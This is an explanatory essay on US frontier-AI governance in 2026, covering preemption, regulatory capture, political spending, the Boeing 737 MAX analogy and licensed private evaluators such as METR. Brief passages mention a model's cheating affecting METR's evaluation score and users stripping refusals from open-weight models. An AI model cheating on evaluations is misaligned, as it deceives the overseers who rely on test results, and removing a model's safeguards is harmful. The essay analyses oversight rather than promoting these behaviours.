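President Trump's June 2026 order on models with advanced hacking abilities lets developers and the federal government jointly select "trusted partners" for early access. The aim is to help defenders of critical infrastructure find weaknesses before attackers do. But each new partner is another place from which the model could leak, a danger shown by the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos in April. If each partner had an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten partners and 63% with 100.

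The benefit of adding a partner depends on whom it can protect. A company that maintains widely used software can protect thousands of customers with one fix, so it should probably be added before a single hospital, which can still benefit from what the model finds. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury Department, to confirm software vulnerabilities and help distribute fixes. This could give many defenders much of the benefit without access to the model, though it would not find mistakes in how a hospital set up its own network.

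When choosing which partners get access, a developer may favour its largest customers, while officials know more about threats but may overlook defenders abroad. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wants a consistent process that gets OpenAI's tools to allies as well as to American defenders. If the two sides disagree, a developer can leave the voluntary process and choose its own partners, but it risks closer national security scrutiny.

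Smaller operators may have little influence on the selection of trusted partners. The law firm's commentary in Mondaq advises operators of critical infrastructure to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen. A rural water company probably can't pay someone to do that, although a national bank can. The agencies could correct for this by looking for important defenders who haven't applied.

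### One national rule or many state rules

In the United States, federal and state governments also disagree, mainly over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days, a deadline between California's usual 15 days and New York's 72 hours. If that were a ceiling on what states may require, seven days would apply everywhere, which would tighten California's rule and loosen New York's. If it were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Developers might then report to everyone within 72 hours, in effect making New York's deadline the national one.

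Trade groups argue that varying state rules are costly, especially for small companies. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Because these requirements conflict, a company can't satisfy them all by following the strictest rule.

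CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The cost argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the states' frontier laws are similar and those in California and New York mostly exempt small companies.

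The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the president has no power to cancel state laws.

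The administration has also opposed a bill from its own party. In February 2026 it told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Since these duties resemble California's, the White House seems to object to state regulation of frontier models even when the rules are modest.

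Many state lawmakers want to keep their power to regulate AI. In June, Fiefia and 202 other lawmakers, from 42 states in all, signed a letter against a draft federal bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Fiefia, who said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI," accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

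OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws until Congress acts, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) says it would support overriding state laws on the same frontier risks once there is a comprehensive federal framework. Lehane argues that states lack the classified information and expertise to make national security decisions. This is a good reason for the federal government to do the testing, but a weaker reason to override disclosure rules, because a state doesn't need classified information to make a company publish a safety plan.

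Anthropic's position has been less steady. In June it told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Later in the year someone leaked a draft bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft proposed common federal standards for disclosing tests and reporting incidents, but left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states.

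Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended narrow, "scalpel-like" preemption. He said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that limits neither federal nor state regulation. But he promised to make clearer that states could also set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that Anthropic's draft bill fell short of the "very strong federal standard" that the company had made its condition for preemption. Amodei's call in November for a federal floor is more favourable to the states than the draft was.

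The FRONTIER Act has moved in the same direction. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws remain in force. It won't always be obvious which state laws are more protective. If the federal rule gave developers 15 days to report any break-in by a model, and a state gave them 72 hours but covered only break-ins that injured someone, the state rule would be faster but would exclude most of the incidents of 2026. A court might have to decide whether the state rule remains in force.

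A floor would also avoid the gap that Khan warns about, in which state protections end before federal testing works. If Congress can't agree, state laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down. That gives the states more bargaining power, and may be why the White House has turned to the courts.

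## How politics and industry influence can weaken government standards

Like firms, officials who set a safety standard bear only part of its costs and benefits. In the two-firm example, full testing cut a model's chance of causing a disaster from 4% to 1%, and a disaster cost 200. Suppose those are yearly chances, and that an official would lose 1 in political support by requiring full testing and 20 if a disaster happened while in office. An official with two years left expects the rule to prevent about 1.2 in political losses, which is more than the 1 lost by imposing it. With ten months left, the rule prevents only 0.5, so the official does better by leaving the decision to a successor, even though the public would gain about 5 from those ten months of testing.

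Officials can also be too strict, because people are more likely to blame them for approving a dangerous model than for delaying useful products.

American voters give officials some reason to be strict about AI. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But a rule on testing matters far more to a handful of companies than to any individual voter, so the companies are much more likely to follow the details and lobby over them.

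### A rule that helps both the public and incumbents

Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), apply the term only where a policy harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about, so it doesn't cover heavy lobbying for a good rule or a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. Officials may sincerely adopt the views of companies that know more than they do. Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most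 of the resources.

A rule can make the public safer and also make incumbents richer. Suppose a developer sells access to a closed model for $6 per unit of use, but would charge $10 if it had no open-weight rival of similar quality. A new law requires every developer to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. The closed developer can comply by switching off its servers. The open-weight developer can't comply because its customers hold their own copies, so it stops releasing models, and the closed developer raises its price to $10. The law protects the public from new models that nobody can recall, and it increases the closed developer's revenue per unit by two-thirds. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar shutdown requirement.

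Even if the rule is good, the higher profit gives the developer a reason to exaggerate the danger and to oppose a narrower rule that would remove most of the danger while leaving its rival in business.

### The open-weight objection

Critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want safety rules partly as protection from cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla report from September 2026 that put the leading closed American models just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors. In July, Axios had reported that both companies were warning US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of their calls for slower development "very suspicious", though she believes they also have real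 safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe worries about a "safety cartel".

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, makes a similar charge in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). He thinks the leading companies are building a "moat" to keep out smaller competitors and giving safety as the reason. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which does not hold back its rivals. Anthropic could add that its June framework exempts smaller developers.

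These replies are good evidence that safety is more than a pretext, but the rules might still benefit the two companies commercially. Open-weight models also pose a danger regardless of anyone's commercial interests, because users can modify a model's parameters to remove its refusals and then distribute the altered version.

Some of the accusers have interests of their own. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI from outside, called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. For this reason, Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture. Motives are hard to establish on either side, so how a rule treats rivals is more useful evidence. Protectionism would be a poor explanation for a rule that held open and closed models to the same hacking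 test and restricted only those that failed, but a much better one for a ban on Chinese models regardless of their test results.

### How companies influence officials

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Open-weight models have probably gained ground since then, so the subject might come up more often today.

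The most common concern was agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and remedies officials consider. Interviewees raised it in 15 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy, 10 for influence through academics, and only 4 for donations and gifts. As an example of agenda-setting, a former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. The state laws that make developers publish and follow a safety framework fit this description, since the leading developers already had such frameworks. But legislators may also have copied existing practice because nothing stricter could pass. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy.

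*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of corporate influence in news coverage of large AI events. It identified 27 patterns, some of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can reveal what companies tried, but seldom whether a rule would otherwise have been different, so the study can't establish how well these methods work.

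### Money in the 2026 elections

Donations became more important after those interviews. In the 2026 midterm elections, AI interests funded two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **What it wants** | One light-touch national framework | Stricter oversight |
| **Main known donors** | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, $25 million; $100 million tied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, half of the $80 million raised by its Public First Action group |
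| **Spending on the midterms** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates elected** | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The donor figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The rest comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both AI companies say they are independent of the groups. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state-level politics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

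Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. The two networks clashed most clearly over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Other legislators may conclude that sponsoring an AI law will attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, though nobody has shown that any of them dropped a bill for this reason. They could also conclude that sponsoring one attracts support, because Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored California's and Colorado's laws, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

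The advertisements often don't mention AI, so voters may not know what a candidate's backers want. Executives can also fund campaigns that conflict with their company's stated policy. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in April Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised some of OpenAI's proposals but, referring to the campaign against Bores, hoped the company would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

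Regulatory capture remains a danger even when political money supports regulation. If legislators who favour strict rules rely on a network that gets much of its money from Anthropic, they may hesitate to support a rule that Anthropic opposes.

### When the race moves to governments

A national rule can end a race between a country's own firms, but its government may then face the same choice against another country. Suppose the two firms in the example belong to different countries, and each government counts its own firm's revenue and its own people's share of any harm. A disaster caused by either firm costs each country 100. If both governments require full testing, each country gets 10 in revenue and expects to lose 2, for a net of 8. If only one allows brief testing, its country nets 9 and the other nets 1. If both allow it, each nets 2.

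In this example, each government does better by 1 if it allows brief testing, whatever the other does, so both allow it and end up with 2 instead of 8. This happens even though the governments care about five times as much of the harm as the firms did.

President Trump has often justified light regulation as necessary to stay ahead of China. In May he said he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). The Associated Press reported that in September he called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. NDTV quotes him telling AI leaders that "whoever wins AI, wins".

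How much delay the United States can accept depends partly on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Mozilla's estimate of just over four months is a rough guide, because it covers open-weight models from all countries and can't include Chinese models that companies have kept private. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the most advanced American models at some tasks, such as building the visible parts of websites, though Moonshot said the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September alone, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV.

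If a 30-day government test delayed every American release equally, a four-month lead over Chinese developers would fall to about three months and then stay there, because American developers could work on the next model during the test. Some Chinese developers might lose time too, if they train their models on the outputs of American ones, as American companies say they do. The Trump administration has itself accepted a delay of this kind, since its export controls kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 18 days in June.

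The case against safety rules is strongest for those that also slow research. If developers use each model to build the next, a 90-day ban on internal use could delay every later generation, and the delays might add up enough to erase a four-month American lead within a few generations. If even a brief Chinese lead in hacking would do lasting damage, a small risk of losing the lead might outweigh the benefit of more testing. American rules also can't make Chinese developers careful, and customers may switch to Chinese models if American ones take too long to arrive.

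On current evidence, a few weeks of testing before release would probably be an acceptable risk for the United States, while a long ban on using new models for research would be riskier without an agreement with China. There is some hope of an agreement because Chinese developers have their own reasons to want safe models. Tom's Hardware mentions that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has set up a dedicated alignment team.

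### Short political horizons

Trump was due to sign the order on frontier model testing on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He said he disliked parts of the text but did not specify which. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* relays a report by the news site Semafor that the delay followed a push by Musk, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to *矽谷大老遊說 AI新行政命令 川普剎車* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times, Sacks warned that voluntary review would become compulsory in practice and that a later Democratic administration could abuse it.

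Trump signed the order on 2 June. It limits early government access to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), down from 90 in the draft. The New York Times had described the draft's range as 14 to 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). If that was accurate, the final order also dropped the 14-day minimum.

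The postponement, Trump's stated reason and the 30-day limit are documented. The reports of the executives' phone calls come from anonymous sources, and the claim that the calls shortened the testing window is inferred from the timing. The executives reportedly wanted more than they got. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the signed order a "fairly major win" for officials who favour safety measures, although he thought it was a mistake. Mowshowitz quotes Ball in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* and adds that the cut to 30 days was probably an improvement, since 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

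Sacks's warning about a Democratic administration shows how elections can discourage officials from creating a regulator. An official may trust their own party with the power to delay a model's release but expect opponents to inherit that power. Elections can also undo existing rules. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies with powerful enough models to share safety test results with the government before release, and Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. A developer that expects the rules to change with the next president has less reason to invest in meeting them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) takes these reversals as evidence that a government can't be assumed to want what safety requires.

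CAISI's leadership has been just as unstable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became its director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

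Testing a former employer's models creates a real conflict of interest, but giving up the shares was a standard way to reduce it. The dispute with Anthropic makes a political motive plausible, though the evidence for one comes from unnamed officials. By November CAISI still had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the arrangement to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. No one has produced an example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have trouble finding one because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports.

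### Government as student and customer

Burns's removal also shows how hard it is to find an expert on frontier models who has never worked for a developer. A regulator that hires from the companies may share their assumptions, but it will know less than they do if it refuses to. Officials without enough expertise have to ask the companies for technical information. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to move arguments into technical detail, where they have most of the data.

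The government also buys AI, which gives it a second reason to care about a developer's safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, which meant that it could keep Claude out of defence work. Courts have since disagreed about the two designations:

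- In August a federal court in California found one of them unlawful, and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing national security work. In its view, the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

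Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

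The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an army shouldn't depend on a supplier that can decide which lawful operations its product will support. The dispute was about how a customer may use a model, not whether the model was safe to release. Still, a government used its national security powers against a developer for keeping restrictions the developer considered necessary. Other developers now have a financial reason to offer the Pentagon fewer restrictions, though there is no public evidence that any has loosened its safeguards because of this case.

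A government could also be too lenient with a company it depends on. If the armed forces relied on one company's model, officials might hesitate to restrict it after a bad test result.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei's preferred model for regulating AI is aviation, whose regulator failed badly over the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US House transportation committee published a long investigation in September 2020.

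Boeing developed the MAX quickly because Airbus was already selling a more fuel-efficient competitor. To make the plane attractive, Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines about $1 million off each plane if such training proved necessary. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. In both crashes, MCAS responded to a false reading from a single sensor.

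The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing also withheld important information. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, although the company's safety analysis assumed about four. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and it admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA staff who decided on training. A jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

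The FAA also made mistakes. Different groups of its staff knew about different parts of MCAS, and none properly assessed the whole system. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months later. Chinese and European regulators then grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

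Congress tightened the aircraft certification system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA approves each of their employees who acts on its behalf. It must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical systems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The certification reforms weren't mainly designed to prevent manufacturing faults like this one, but investigators also criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories.

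Several of these problems could arise with AI. A developer may change a model after the main tests, as Boeing changed MCAS. Evaluators paid or employed by a developer may feel pressure to approve its model. An official who sees only part of the evidence may miss a danger that a colleague could have spotted. The FAA had the power to overrule Boeing, but an AI agency would have only part of that power under one option in Anthropic's framework.

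The comparison is also discouraging because the FAA had advantages that an AI regulator would lack, including detailed standards, thousands of staff and decades of accident data. Still, airline crashes in the United States have become very rare under the same system, so the case doesn't show that aviation would be safer without a regulator. The FAA could also ground the MAX when it finally decided to, which a regulator couldn't do with an open-weight model.

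### Matching protections to failures

The protections that people propose for an AI regulator address different failures, and most have costs of their own.

| Protection | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Powers limited to named risks** | The Pentagon's use of a security power in a dispute over contract terms | Officials can stretch a vague term such as "national security" |
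| **Published reasons** | The unexplained change from 90 days to 30, and the claims about lobbying behind it | Some evidence has to stay secret |
| **Court review** | Retaliation against a company that criticises the government | Courts may take longer than a model stays current |
| **Stable funding and a fixed term for the director** | The turnover at CAISI and its need for developers' resources | A later Congress can change both |
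| **Limits on moving between firm and regulator** | Officials who go easy on a company they hope to join | Fewer experts will take the job |

Limiting the government's powers helps only if the law defines the risks by specific test results. If the Commerce Department had needed a failed hacking test to act against Fable 5 in June, it would have had to show the extent of the bypass that Amazon found. Publishing its reasons would also have helped, because other researchers could have checked them. If the evidence is secret, a judge or a congressional committee with security clearance could review it instead.

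Anthropic has already won one victory in court, but the litigation began in March and was still going in November. If an agency blocked a model for that long, the model would lose most of its value even if the developer won. Congress could require courts to decide such cases within weeks. A short deadline would also prevent developers from using long lawsuits to keep dangerous models on sale.

If CAISI had enough money of its own, it could turn down computing power from the companies it tests. A levy on developers could raise that money, as long as Congress set the rate and no company could withhold payment over a result it disliked. A fixed term would make it harder to remove a director after only four days in the job, but it would also protect a bad director.

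The restriction on changing jobs needs the most care. Burns had already given up his shares, so a rule requiring that would not have stopped CAISI from hiring him. A ban on hiring anyone from a developer would have excluded him, along with many of the people best able to test a frontier model. It seems better to let experts join from industry, keep them away from decisions about their former employer for a year or two, and make them wait before they return to industry. Wei and colleagues also recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, which would reduce the need to get it from companies.

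None of these protections would stop a government from weakening a standard because it feared another state. Preventing that would require a common minimum standard between countries. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* calls full agreement unrealistic, but argues that a shared baseline between the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to stop developers moving to wherever the rules are weakest. If the third were China, the agreement would also cover the rival that American officials cite most often when they argue against strict rules. Each government would still gain by secretly allowing shorter testing, so each would need a way to check what the others' developers were doing.

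## Private evaluators licensed or supervised by government

A government that has too few testers of its own can license private ones. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under their proposal, government sets an outcome that developers must achieve, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses several private organisations to sell regulatory services to developers. These organisations can compete on price, speed and method, but they must all hold developers to the same safety requirement.

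A private evaluator can offer higher salaries than CAISI, profit from finding a cheaper test, and work across borders. In their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark point out that private regulators can adapt their services to governments with different requirements. One evaluator could test a model once and compare the result with American, British and European limits, so the developer wouldn't have to go through three tests in a row. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI rules to industry, has backed a market in AI testing companies. In his June essay, Amodei says compulsory testing could be organised through either regulatory markets or a government agency. Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances.

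### From licence to loss of licence

Harrow, the hypothetical developer with the weak one-hour test, might go through such a system as follows:

1. The government decides that at most 5% of untrained people should be able to break into an office network with a model's help. It licenses four evaluators that have shown they can measure this.
2. Harrow gets an evaluator. In Clark and Hadfield's design, it picks one of the four and pays the fee. A government could assign one instead.
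3. Harrow gives the evaluator the finished model, with and without safeguards, and the records of its own tests.
4. The evaluator chooses a method. It might give 40 volunteers eight hours each, or use a cheaper test that it has shown to be as accurate.
5. Seven volunteers get in. The evaluator reports this to Harrow and the government, along with any limits on its access.
6. The government forbids the release until a changed version passes. Amodei would leave this decision to the government, while Hadfield and Clark would also let private regulators penalise violations.
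7. The government retests some of the models that each evaluator has passed. An evaluator that had passed Harrow's model would lose its licence.

Officials can't judge evaluators by waiting to see whose models cause disasters, because even a lenient evaluator can go years without one. Suppose the models that a strict evaluator passes carry a 1% chance of disaster each year, and those that a lenient one passes carry 4%. After ten years, the strict evaluator has a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 66% chance. The government therefore has to check the evaluators' tests directly, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to do without.

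### The price of an honest report

A lenient report lets Harrow launch earlier. An honest one benefits Harrow if the test finds a fault that would have driven customers away, or if buyers trust a strict evaluator's approval. Officials need honest reports to know about dangers, but a lenient report lets them avoid a dispute with a large company and gives them someone to blame later. People outside the deal, such as the owners of the office networks, benefit only from an honest report.

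The evaluator's choice depends heavily on who hires it. Suppose its licence is worth $20 million in future profit, of which $5 million would come from Harrow. If it fails Harrow's model, Harrow goes elsewhere and the evaluator is left with $15 million. If it passes the model, it keeps the full $20 million unless a government retest exposes the false result, in which case it loses everything. Passing the model therefore has the higher expected profit if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If Harrow provides half of the evaluator's profit, that threshold rises to 50%. There are only about five frontier developers, so an evaluator could easily depend that much on one of them.

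If the government assigns the evaluator and pays it a fixed fee, Harrow can't pressure the evaluator by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Even a small chance of being exposed then makes honesty the better choice for the evaluator.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on all 473 plants that were subject to audits in two heavily polluted regions. Half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

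- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- They sent an independent technical agency back to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For particulates (fine matter in the air), they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while 59% actually did. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants they audited also polluted less. The reduction was 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the differences between plants, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants.

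The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so random assignment alone might have achieved much less. The package would also be harder to apply to AI. An agency can repeat a chimney smoke reading and compare the two numbers, but METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, so two honest evaluators could disagree widely. Repeating the test would expose invented results but might not show which evaluator's method was better.

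Because there are so few developers, an evaluator assigned to Harrow at random may still want a consulting contract from Harrow, free use of its models, or a job there. Random assignment also gives evaluators less time to learn about each developer. When METR studied Anthropic this autumn, its view of what might slow the company's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator that moved to a new developer every month might never learn that much. Two-year assignments would be a reasonable compromise. Paying evaluators from a common fund is easier to copy, since it requires neither hundreds of firms nor an agreed way to measure danger.

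### What developers agreed to in 2026

Under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, developers still choose their own evaluators. The most extensive arrangement is at Anthropic, which announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The six can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

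UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access for evaluators. Only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely, while those in the bottom tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, but UA.News gives no terms for it, so OpenAI could be promising access at any of the three tiers.

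METR's study of how fast Anthropic is developing its models was a separate project with weaker publication rights. The table compares it with the embedded team and the auditors that companies promised to engage under the White House Accord of 29 September.

| | METR's study of development speed | METR's embedded team | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the evaluator** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Each company |
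| **Who pays** | METR's donors | METR's donors | Not specified |
| **Access** | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff | Not specified |
| **Freedom to publish** | Anthropic could redact anything not already public | Redactions only in set categories | Not specified; reports go to a board committee |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | None | None |

The Accord calls for each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The auditor checks whether the company's controls are working and reports to an independent committee of its board. The Accord does not specify a government-appointed auditor or a common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It is one page long, as Crowell &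 Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes, so it leaves companies much to decide. For example, one company could comply by publishing a critical audit and another by showing its directors a favourable one.

Two California bills from 2025 come closer to Clark and Hadfield's proposal. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw the designation from a body that did the job badly. Certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The private bodies could not stop a release, because developers could still release uncertified models. The legal protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it would also make a lenient certificate more valuable. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits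 required by state law, give people a way to report misconduct, and limit auditors' freedom to take jobs with companies they had audited. Companies would still choose their own auditors.

### METR's November review

METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The data included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The estimate rests partly on the models' scores on a combined set of benchmarks, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with considerable uncertainty.

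In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Under a licensing law, a regulator could have ruled on that disagreement. Anthropic currently decides what its threshold requires, and it said it would publish its own analysis within weeks.

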